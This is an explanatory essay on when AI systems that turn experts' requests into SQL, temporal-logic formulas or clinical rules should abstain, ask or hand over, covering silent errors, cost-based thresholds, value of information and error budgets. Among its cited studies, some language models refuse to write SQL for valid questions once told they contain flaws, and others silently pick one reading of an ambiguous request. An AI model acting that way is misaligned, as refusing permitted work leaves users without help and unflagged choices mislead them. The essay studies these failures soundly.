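# When an AI that turns expert intent into specifications or code should abstain

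## What an AI intermediary does, and what its mistakes cost

An AI intermediary turns what an expert says in ordinary language into something a machine executes. For example, it might turn an analyst's question into a database query, or an engineer's description of how a robot should move into a logical formula from which other software computes the robot's controls. Most current intermediaries are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are appealing because formal languages take a long time to learn and most experts haven't learned them. The query, rule, specification or program that an intermediary produces is the *translation*. A *translation error* is a difference between what the translation means and what the expert intended.

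An intermediary can *abstain* from translating a request by asking the expert a question, handing the work to a person, or declining. A wrong translation may cause far more trouble than a question would have, but an intermediary that asks about everything saves nobody any work, so the problem is deciding when to abstain.

### Three translations

Databases come first because researchers have studied them most. SQL is the standard language for querying them. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) discusses a request for the "average rental price per day" of a set of films. Suppose the set has two films that each rent for $6, one for two days and the other for six. One query averages the two daily prices, $3 and $1, and returns $2.00. Another divides the average price, $6, by the average rental period, four days, and returns $1.50. Both queries are short and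 run successfully, and either fits the request.

Engineers often specify robot tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen over time. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". The formula is ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2, where ◇ means "at some time", □ "at all times", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". Control software can then compute a controller that satisfies the formula by construction, but this guarantee covers only the formula. For "visit street 5, then house 4", the right formula is ◇(street_5 ∧ ◇house_4). Without the brackets, the robot may go to the house first and still satisfy the formula. Schön and colleagues therefore count a translation as correct only if exactly the same sequences of events satisfy both it and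 the formula the user intended.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to turn British cancer guidelines into logic rules. One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and any of seven other symptoms. The rule opens with `consider("CT", "urgent") :- age(X), X >= 60`, where `:-` means "if", and the remaining conditions follow. Every rule the system generated was valid code, but three clinicians judged only about 55% of the output correct when they compared it with the lung cancer guideline. Part of the shortfall came from recommendations that produced no rule, which a reviewer can notice. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent", in an otherwise plausible rule.

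### Where translation errors come from

Some requests can be read in several ways. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives the example of asking how many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. "Over 18" could mean age at diagnosis or age now. The person who asked can settle which is meant, or failing that a convention of the field can, but skill in SQL cannot.

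Other requests lack information the translation needs. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and clock times to temporal logic. In its example, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some point between seconds 10 and 150, then signal x₂ should decrease for the next 30 seconds. The formula must contain a number for the size of the decrease, and the request gives none. The request is also ambiguous, because the 30 seconds could start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2 or fall anywhere in the longer period. The system asks the user about each gap in turn.

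Sometimes the request is clear and the model still gets it wrong. The finished formula in the same example is valid, but it seems to be such a mistake. The user has already explained that the 30 seconds begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. By the paper's definitions, however, the formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 from second 0 to second 30, even if x₁ does not exceed 0.2 until second 100. It also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a level below 0.5.

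Ambiguity, missing information and mistranslation call for different remedies. Asking the expert a question can repair an ambiguous or incomplete request, but it does much less for a mistranslation, because the expert has already been clear. A second reader is more useful in that case. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi base their method on this difference. The user should get a question when the model finds several distinct interpretations of a request, and a person should review the query when the model's answers vary even with the interpretation held fixed.

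### Errors that run

A query with a misspelt column name stops with an error message, and the analyst loses a minute. Xu and colleagues call this kind of failure safe because the user can see it. A *silent error* is a translation error that runs or passes the machine's checks with no sign of being wrong. An analyst who does not read SQL sees $1.50, an ordinary price, and puts it in the report. On the film request, all four models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that another calculation was possible, and only one of those supplied it.

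Small choices like this can matter a good deal. The same paper cites an influential economic study that reported that high public debt slows growth. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as a country with many. When each year is counted equally and the data are corrected, high-debt countries grew by 2.2% a year, compared with −0.1% in the study. Part of the difference comes from the data corrections, and the economists made their errors without AI. But an AI intermediary makes similar choices on many requests, for users who never see them.

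Automatic checks can miss many changes in meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) studied the translation of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It used 2,183 pairs of English and formal statements, some of them with a changed meaning. Type-checking, the routine test that a statement is well formed, caught 41.2% of the changed pairs, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. Even a formal statement with a valid proof may not be the theorem the mathematician intended.

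Better technology may make silent errors a larger share of the errors that remain. The robot translator of Schön and colleagues is designed so that it cannot produce an ill-formed formula. This helps, but it removes the errors that are easy to detect and leaves formulas that are well-formed but wrong.

### Proceed, ask, hand over or decline

The intermediary can proceed, or it can abstain by asking the expert a question, handing the request over, or declining it. Asking suits a request that lacks information the expert can supply. Handing over suits a clear request that the model handles unreliably. Declining suits a request that no translation could satisfy, such as a question about facts the database does not hold.

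The *fallback* is whoever or whatever does the work when the intermediary abstains. It also takes time and makes errors. A colleague who writes the query by hand may take a day and still get it wrong. In some settings there is hardly any fallback. For example, Schön and colleagues want a translator that works on board a robot, without a network connection and without asking the user for clarification.

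An intermediary can err by returning a wrong translation or by withholding a right one. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a model's instructions can reduce the first error while increasing the second. It tested 16 language models on 1,800 database questions and a flawed version of each. Under an ordinary instruction to write SQL, the models on average wrote it for 98.8% of the original questions and detected only 31.9% of the flaws. When the instruction asserted that the question contained a flaw, every model detected at least 85% of the flaws. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which had written SQL for all the original questions under the ordinary instruction, now wrote it for only 35% of them.

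That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The assertion was false for the original questions, so some of the drop may come from models following instructions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still wrote SQL for 94% of them. Many of the original questions also come from BIRD, a standard test set. Xu and colleagues found that about one in ten of BIRD's development questions leaves open a choice that changes the answer, and a model may be right to withhold SQL for those.

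### The potassium alert

A physician might ask for a rule that alerts staff when a patient's potassium is high "on two consecutive results". High blood potassium can be life-threatening and needs rapid treatment, but the physician wants two results because a single high one is weak evidence and treating a false one is dangerous. Stephan, Riede and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperkalemia or Not?*, examined the records of 2,440 emergency patients in Basel who had a high first result and a repeat test on the same day. The repeat was normal in 35% of them. In most of those cases, red blood cells had burst in the first sample, which raises the reading. The share among all high results could be lower, because physicians probably repeat the results they doubt. *The Paradox of Hyperkalaemia* illustrates the danger of treating a false result with the case of an 89-year-old man whose potassium fell too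 low after treatment by the usual protocol.

"Two high results" could mean two in a row, however far apart, or two within a day. If high means 5.5 millimoles per litre or more, a patient with 5.8 on Monday and 5.9 on Thursday, and no test in between, triggers only the in-a-row rule. A patient with 5.8 at 8 a.m., 4.9 at noon and 5.9 at 6 p.m. triggers only the within-a-day rule. Code for either rule would run, and would pass a quick test with two high results an hour apart.

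Researchers who depend on such a phrase define it. For example, the drug trial *Correction of serum potassium with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate in Japanese patients* required "two consecutive" results to be about 60 minutes apart and within one day before the first dose.

The physician's request also lacks a number for "high", and the choice of cutoff affects how many patients qualify. In *Impact of hyperkalaemia definition on incidence assessment*, a study of 19,194 patients with heart failure, 26.7% had a result above the normal range, 17.0% had one of at least 5.5, and 11.2% had one at least 10% above the top of the normal range. Even with both points settled, the model could write a rule that fires on a single result.

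Answering a question would take the physician perhaps a minute. A wrong rule might miss emergencies or raise false alarms for every patient it covers until somebody notices. The *cost ratio* is the harm done by a wrong translation divided by the harm done by abstaining. If the wrong rule does fifty times as much harm as asking the question, the cost ratio is 50.

### One hundred requests

Suppose an intermediary handles 100 requests and gives each translation a confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that the translation is right. It returns the translation if the confidence is at least 75% and abstains otherwise. A *correctness check* then labels all 100 translations right or wrong, including those withheld. The check might involve running queries on a test database or asking experts. The figures are invented.

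| Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Wrong | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 | returned |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 5 | returned |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 12 | withheld |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 returned, 20 withheld |

*Coverage* is the share of requests for which the intermediary returns a translation, here 80%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the returned translations: 8 of 80, or 10%. *Joint risk* is the share of all requests that end in a returned and wrong translation: 8 of 100, or 8%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls joint risk "generalized risk" and explains why one needs both risk measures. Selective risk matters to a physician who has received a rule, while joint risk matters to a hospital judging the system as a whole. The hospital should also look at coverage, since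 a system that returns nothing has a joint risk of zero.

The difference matters once a deployer sets an *error budget* (α) in advance, which is the highest error rate it will accept. With α at 8%, this intermediary stays within the budget if α limits joint risk but exceeds it if α limits selective risk. Raising the threshold to 95% would lower selective risk to 5% and joint risk to 3%, with coverage at 60%.

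*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The intermediary in the table is perfectly calibrated at 95% confidence, where 57 of 60 translations are right, and at 75%, where 15 of 20 are right. It is overconfident at 60%, where only 8 of 20 (40%) are right.

*AUROC* measures how well confidence ranks right translations above wrong ones. It is the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right translation, in which the wrong one has the lower confidence, counting a tie as half. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. Each of the 12 wrong translations at 60% ranks below 72 right ones and ties with 8, so it scores 76. Each of the 5 at 75% scores 64.5, and each of the 3 at 95% scores 28.5. The total is 1,320, so the AUROC is 1,320 / 1,600 = 0.825. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

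A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC. If the intermediary had stated 80% for every request, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall, since 80 of 100 were right, but its AUROC would have been 0.5, which is useless for choosing where to abstain. Changing the bottom row's 60% to 40% would fix the calibration without changing the AUROC. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats finding a more informative score, calibrating it and setting a threshold as separate operations.

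The table also shows both kinds of mistake, with eight wrong translations returned and eight right ones withheld. The right threshold depends on how harmful one kind of mistake is relative to the other, so the equal counts don't make 75% a good choice.

All these figures are only as accurate as the correctness check, which compares the model's answer with a reference query. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates that 17.5% of 508 text-to-SQL questions had a defective reference query. One such query searches for a student under "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, but the database stores the name with capitals. The query finds nobody, so the check marks a model wrong if it finds the student's phone number.

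### The kinds of evidence

Decision theory can produce a rule for abstaining from the probability of an error and how harmful an error is relative to abstaining, but it doesn't supply that probability. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on the error rate even when the model's confidence is unreliable, but only under assumptions about how closely future requests resemble past ones. Test sets with known answers can be used to measure whether the model's confidence is reliable.

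Controlled trials on queries, formulas and code can show whether abstaining improves results. Some use a program in place of the user. Related experiments vary the stakes or train models to abstain, and benchmarks test whether coding agents ask when something is missing. Usage data show what deployed assistants do with real people, but seldom whether the translation was right. Studies of people can show how many wrong translations an expert would catch before they did harm. Accident reports and the safety standards that followed best show how large the harm can be, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because nobody reports the requests that went well.

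## Theory: how costs set the point at which to abstain

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong translation costs C, abstaining costs A, and a right translation costs nothing. If the chance of an error is p, returning the translation costs pC on average, while abstaining always costs A. Returning it is the cheaper choice when pC < A, which means when

p < A/C.

A/C is one divided by the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 50, as in the potassium example, the limit is 1/50, or 2%, so the intermediary should return the rule only if it is more than 98% likely to be right.

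Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on pattern recognition. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) give the usual modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. An error costs 1, abstaining costs c, and the system answers only if its confidence is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, its confidence must be above 80%. They also point out that the system doesn't need to know its exact confidence, only whether it is above the threshold. In this example, it answers whether its confidence is 88% or 96%. This helps less when the threshold is 98%, because it takes hundreds of checked translations to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.

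A right translation also has a cost, because someone has to read it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore subtracts this cost from both A and C before dividing. If a right translation costs 1, a question 5 and a wrong translation 201, the limit is 4/200, which is again 2%.

We can apply the rule to the hundred invented requests from the first section. The table shows the total cost of four policies at three cost ratios, with the cost of each abstention set to 1.

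| Policy | Wrong and returned | Withheld | Cost at ratio 2 | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Return everything | 20 | 0 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Return at 75% confidence or more | 8 | 20 | **36** | 100 | 420 |
| Return at 95% only | 3 | 40 | 46 | **70** | 190 |
| Return nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

The 75% threshold is best only when a wrong translation is about 1.7 to 4 times as bad as abstaining. When the ratio is between 4 and 20, the intermediary should return only the translations with 95% confidence. Above 20, it should return nothing, because even its most confident translations are wrong 5% of the time. The potassium alert's ratio is 50, so this intermediary isn't good enough to use there without a check on everything it writes.

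### Errors that cost different amounts

An alert rule that misses emergencies is usually much worse than one that raises false alarms. If the possible errors have probabilities p₁, p₂, … and costs C₁, C₂, …, the expected cost of returning the translation is p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …. The intermediary should return it only if this sum is below A, the cost of abstaining.

Suppose a rule that raises false alarms costs 20, a rule that misses emergencies costs 1,000, and a question costs 5. One draft rule has a 4% chance of raising false alarms and no chance of missing an emergency, so returning it costs 0.8 on average. Another has a 3% chance of raising false alarms and a 1% chance of missing emergencies, so returning it costs 0.6 + 10 = 10.6 on average. The intermediary should return the first draft and ask about the second. No threshold on overall confidence can separate the two, because both are 96%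 likely to be right.

In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, Hu (2011) analyzes a system that sorts things into two categories. Each answer can be wrong in only one way, so each has its own limit on the chance of error, equal to the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of that error. With the figures above, an answer that risks a false alarm would need a chance of error below 25%, and one that risks a missed emergency would need a chance below 0.5%. A translation can fail in both ways at once, so an intermediary needs the sum.

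The cost of abstaining can also vary. A question that takes a minute to ask at a desk may be impossible to ask during a resuscitation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets this cost differ from case to case and extends Chow's rule to numerical answers. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the system should abstain when the variance of the right answer exceeds the cost of abstaining.

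This applies to missing numbers, such as the cutoff for "high" potassium. Suppose the physician is equally likely to mean 5.0, 5.5 or 6.0 millimoles per litre, and that a cutoff half a unit off costs 15. A guess of 5.5 is wrong two times in three, so it costs 10 on average, and the intermediary should ask the physician when a question costs less than 10. Squaring the error is mathematically convenient, but it treats a cutoff that is too high, which misses patients, as no worse than one equally far too low, which only adds alarms.

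### The same rule as a scoring scheme

People who test language models usually express the costs as points. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. A model with confidence c expects c − (1 − c)λ points from answering. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, this is at least zero when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If a mistake loses 1 point, the model should answer at 50% confidence or more. If it loses 10, the threshold is 90.9%, and if it loses 100, the threshold is 99.0%. These thresholds again follow from Chow's rule. A right answer earns 1 point, so abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a mistake with penalty λ scores 1 + λ points less. The cost ratio is therefore 1 + λ, and a cost ratio of 50 corresponds to a penalty of 49.

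*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold and works back to the penalty. It proposes that test instructions state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The penalty is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. (At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

Only the differences between the scores matter, so scoring schemes that look different can imply the same behaviour. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses one prompt that deducts 3 points for a mistake and gives 0 for "I don't know", and another that gives 0 for a mistake and 0.75 for "I don't know". Both imply a confidence threshold of 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a third scheme, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ and a mistake loses τ, so the expected score from answering is confidence minus τ.

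When λ is zero, the threshold is also zero, and a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. The formula describes the best response to a penalty, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to the penalty.

A single λ also treats every error alike, which the potassium rules showed to be a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts this in order to propose a scheme that test makers could agree on. It considers penalties that match real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a fair reason for a public benchmark to use arbitrary penalties, but a hospital that deploys an intermediary knows its application and its users, so it can try to set penalties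 that better reflect the harm.

### When the fallback also makes mistakes

So far, abstaining has had a fixed cost, as if whoever took over always got the translation right. Suppose instead that handing a request to a colleague costs h in time and delay, and that the colleague gets it wrong with probability q. Abstaining then costs h + qC on average. The intermediary should return its own translation when pC < h + qC, which means when

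p < q + h/C.

Suppose a wrong translation costs 1,000 and handing the task to a colleague costs 5. If the colleague is never wrong, the intermediary should hand over when its chance of error exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the colleague errs 2% of the time, a handover costs 25 on average (5 plus 2% of 1,000), and the limit rises to 2.5%. An intermediary with a 1.5% chance of error should then return its translation, at an average cost of 15. A deployer who assumed a perfect colleague would expect the handover to cost only 5 and would wrongly choose it.

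| Cost of a wrong translation | Limit with a perfect fallback | Limit with a fallback that errs 2% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 2.005% |

As C grows, the limit falls towards zero with a perfect fallback, but only towards q with a real one. Handing over increases the danger if the colleague is more likely than the system to make the same mistake, so the system should not hand over at every doubt, even when a mistake would be catastrophic.

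The formula assumes that an error costs the same whoever makes it, which may not be true. A colleague can remember an odd request and mention it later. If half of the colleague's errors are caught before they do harm, their average cost drops from 1,000 to 500, and the limit falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for this. In its general form, handing over costs β every time, plus α when the expert is wrong, and α need not equal the cost of the machine's error.

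### Learning to defer

The colleague's error rate also varies between requests. Suppose an intermediary is wrong 5% of the time on both billing and laboratory data, while the colleague is wrong 1% of the time on billing data and 8% on laboratory data. With the costs above, the intermediary should hand over a request when its own error rate exceeds 1.5% for billing or 8.5% for laboratory data. It should therefore hand over the billing requests and keep the laboratory ones, even though its error rate is the same for both.

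Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the general approach *learning to defer*. They give the example of a skin cancer screening system that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Ordinarily it should pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system may do better to give its own uncertain answer.

Their method trains the system on its own error when it answers and on the doctor's error when it passes the case on, plus an optional penalty for passing. They prove that ordinary abstention is a special case of this method. If the doctor's expected error were the same on every case, it would act as another fixed penalty, and the method would reduce to Chow's setting. A real doctor's expected error varies from case to case, so the penalty for abstaining does too.

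Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the system's chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. This is the formula above with h = 0. They also allow a penalty for consulting the expert that varies by case.

Training a model together with its rule for deferring to an expert can work better than training the model alone and then comparing its estimated error rate with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of data, the larger of which the expert already classifies perfectly. The model can only separate classes with a straight line. When trained alone, it fits one line to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Training it with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert,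 so the model can fit the smaller one well.

Most deployers of an intermediary probably cannot get this gain, because they buy access to a finished model and cannot retrain it. They can still compare error rates, but few of them have the data to do so. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from cases with a known right answer and a record of the expert's decision. For an intermediary, one person would have to write queries by hand for requests that the model also translated, and another would have to check both. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decisions even in better-studied fields, and tested their method on partly simulated ones.

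### What a question is worth

Unlike a handover, which replaces the intermediary's work with somebody else's, a question gives the intermediary information to write a better translation. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the result, and a question is worth asking only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

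Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss is 200 for a wrong guess and 4 for asking a question. If the intermediary acts on the more likely reading, its expected loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If it asks, and the expert's answer settles which reading is right, it loses 4. The information is worth 20, so asking reduces the expected loss by 16. Guessing would make sense only if the intermediary were more than 98% sure of a reading.

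Now suppose that both readings give the same result. This can happen with the film request from the first section. If both films cost $6 for three days, both ways of averaging give $2.00. The intermediary is no surer what the analyst meant, but a wrong guess costs nothing, so the question is worth nothing and asking wastes 4. (This holds for a query that runs once. If the analyst saves it and runs it every month, the readings may diverge when a film with a different rental period arrives.)

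*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the calculation into a procedure for AI agents. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out how well its best action would do now. For each question it could ask, it then works out how well its best action would do after each possible answer, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is the improvement of this average over acting now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

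They compared this procedure with several alternatives, including the common practice of asking until the model's confidence reaches a set threshold. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task and cost. None of the tasks was a translation, and the questions had only a few possible answers, which makes the calculation much easier than for an open question about a clinical rule.

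A related method chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's intention. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method ignores whether the answer would change the outcome, so it would ask the film question even when both queries return $2.00. In a test on household tasks, the paper's method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. The paper's method also did about six points better than a system that always asked. A language model played the user in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about how real people react to questions.

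How much a question reduces uncertainty is also a poor guide to its value when some errors are worse than others. Suppose "high" potassium could mean at least 5.5 or at least 6.0. If the physician meant 5.5 and the rule uses 6.0, it misses patients, for a loss of 1,000. If the physician meant 6.0 and the rule uses 5.5, it adds alarms, for a loss of 50. When the two readings are equally likely, an intermediary that can't ask should write 5.5. It then loses 25 on average, so asking would save 25. When 6.0 is 95% likely, it should still write 5.5, the reading that is only 5% likely, because that loses 47.5 on average and writing 6.0 loses 50. Asking would now save 47.5, almost twice as much as before, although the intermediary is far surer what the physician meant.

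Asking the question is worth most when the two options cost about the same. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* reports a similar result by Mehrez and Stulman, that perfect information is worth most to a person who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting something.

The value of a question also depends on what happens after a wrong guess. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user correct the assistant, asking often has no advantage over acting first under their method. In the example with two readings, suppose a correction costs 6. If the user notices every wrong guess, acting costs 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average, far less than asking. But a wrong guess that the user misses still costs 200, so acting first has a lower average cost than asking only if the user notices more than about 82% of wrong guesses. Silent errors are by definition hard to notice, so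 an intermediary should be cautious about relying on corrections.

Asking a question doesn't help with errors that the answer wouldn't prevent. If the 10% chance of error came entirely from the model's trouble with SQL, it would still be 10% after the analyst answered.

### When nobody knows the costs

All of these rules require costs that deployers often don't know. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, gives three reasons: costs are hard to estimate, they differ between kinds of error, and they can change after the system is in use. For example, a false diagnosis of cancer and a missed one both cause suffering, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Hu observes that the application may supply the costs of errors, while the cost of abstaining is generally unknown. For an intermediary, the reverse seems true, because a minute of a physician's time is fairly easy to price and a missed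 emergency is not.

A disagreement about costs may not change the best policy, though. With the hundred requests above, the same policy is best for every cost ratio between 4 and 20, so a physician who puts the ratio at 5 and a manager who puts it at 15 would set the same threshold. If one of them says 5 and the other says 50, they disagree about whether to use the intermediary at all, so it is worth finding out more about the costs.

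Another approach is to set a limit on something easier to measure. Pietraszek's *bounded-abstention* model, which Guan describes, caps the share of cases on which the system may abstain and minimises the cost of errors on the rest. It requires the relative costs of different errors, but not the cost of abstaining. This suits a team that can handle only a limited number of handovers a day. Pietraszek's *bounded-improvement* model instead fixes the accuracy of the answers the system gives, which amounts to an error budget, and minimises abstention.

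Setting such a limit still involves a judgement about costs. If a hospital lets the intermediary in the table abstain on at most 20 of the 100 requests, the threshold becomes 75%, which is the best choice only if a wrong translation costs less than four times as much as abstaining. The limit may be reasonable if it reflects a real shortage of staff, because each handover then displaces other work and costs more than it appears to. If somebody picked 20% because it sounded moderate, the hospital has made an assumption about the relative cost of errors without noticing. Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, similarly complain that the right bound is hard to determine without prior knowledge.

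An overall limit can also spread abstentions very unevenly. Guan and colleagues tested a bounded-abstention method on abalone data in which one category made up 8% of cases. With abstention limited to about 10% overall, the method abstained on 30% of that category, and with a limit of 30%, it abstained on 73%. Their own method sets a separate limit for each category and stayed close to those limits. An intermediary could similarly stay within its overall limit but give almost no help with, say, requests about children's doses.

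Zhang and Hu go further and set thresholds without any cost information. Their method picks the thresholds at which the system's outputs, including its abstentions, carry the most information about the true categories. These thresholds still imply costs, which the paper shows how to calculate and which depend on how common each category is in the data. That may be a sensible default when rare categories matter more, but how often emergencies happen doesn't indicate how bad it is to miss one.

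Guan's more modest proposal produces a set of options in which reducing one kind of error always increases another, and leaves the choice to people. The table of four policies can be used the same way. A committee that cannot agree on a cost ratio may still be able to choose between 8 errors with 20 handovers and 3 errors with 40 handovers.

A developer who trains a model for many customers can't know any of their cost ratios. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by averaging over all possible thresholds. The model gives an answer and a confidence p. If p is below a threshold t, the model abstains and earns 2t − 1. Otherwise, it earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. The model earns the most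 on average by stating its true chance of being right, and each customer can apply a threshold afterwards.

Even when the costs are agreed, the point at which to abstain depends on the deployer's attitude to risk. The formulas in this section treat a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100, but many organisations would pay more than 100 to avoid the gamble. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes between the money that information is expected to bring and its value to someone who cares about risk. A cautious deployer should set stricter limits than the formulas give, provided that the fallback is safer.

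### The price of overconfidence

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. An intermediary that is overconfident about time windows but not about cutoffs could likewise use a stricter threshold for requests that mention time.

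The harm from a wrong confidence estimate depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose that abstaining costs 1, the fallback is perfect, and an intermediary states 99.9% confidence in translations that are right 98% of the time.

| Cost ratio | Highest acceptable chance of error | Average cost of returning | Loss compared with abstaining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 5% | 0.4 | none |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | 1 |
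| 500 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |

The intermediary returns the translation in all three cases because its stated chance of error is only 0.1%. At a cost ratio of 20, this is the right decision despite its overconfidence. At 100 and 500 it should have abstained, and the loss from its overconfidence is nine times as large at 500 as at 100. Wang and colleagues give a general formula for the loss from a wrong decision, which is (1 + λ) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. Using the true chance of being right as the confidence gives the losses in the table. Once the cost ratio passes 1,000, even a stated confidence of 99.9% is too low, and the intermediary abstains. An intermediary that states 100% confidence never abstains, however high the cost ratio.

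Underconfidence has a much lower cost per request than overconfidence. An intermediary that abstains when it should have gone ahead wastes at most the cost of one abstention, provided the fallback is perfect. This is a reason to distrust high confidence more than low confidence when errors have a high cost, though a system that is underconfident about everything is useless.

Theory can't supply the true chance of error. Guan and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to know such probabilities exactly, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a scoring rule rewards a model for acting on its chance of success but doesn't ensure that the model knows that chance. Theory also can't supply the costs, which depend on how a wrong query or alert affects people after it runs.

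## Theory: promising an error rate, and the limits of such promises

A deployer who can't quantify the harm of an error can instead set a maximum error rate and let the intermediary return as many translations as that limit allows. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes this approach with neural networks that classify images. It builds on a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener about *selective classification*, in which a system may answer "don't know" and is judged by both its selective risk and its coverage.

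The intermediary first needs a *score* for each translation, such as its confidence that the translation is right. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the method uses it only to rank translations. The deployer then collects a *calibration set*, a sample of requests whose translations a correctness check has labelled right or wrong. For programs, *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) gets these labels from automatically generated tests. A statistical procedure uses the labels to find the lowest score at which the intermediary may return a translation. The resulting guarantee depends on the labels being right. It holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score makes the intermediary abstain more often.

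### Allowing for luck

Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%. Among the hundred invented requests from the first section, 60 translations had 95% confidence, and 3 of them were wrong. That is an error rate of 5%, but if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 60 would still contain three or fewer errors about 14% of the time. So a deployer who wants to be 90% sure of staying within the limit can't accept the 95% threshold yet.

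*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general procedure. The deployer chooses the error budget α, a list of candidate thresholds, and δ, the acceptable chance of picking a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α. For each threshold, the deployer calculates the probability that a system with a true error rate of α would do at least as well on the calibration set as the actual system did. The threshold passes if that probability is at most δ.

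Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds, which makes every test stricter. Another is to test them in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

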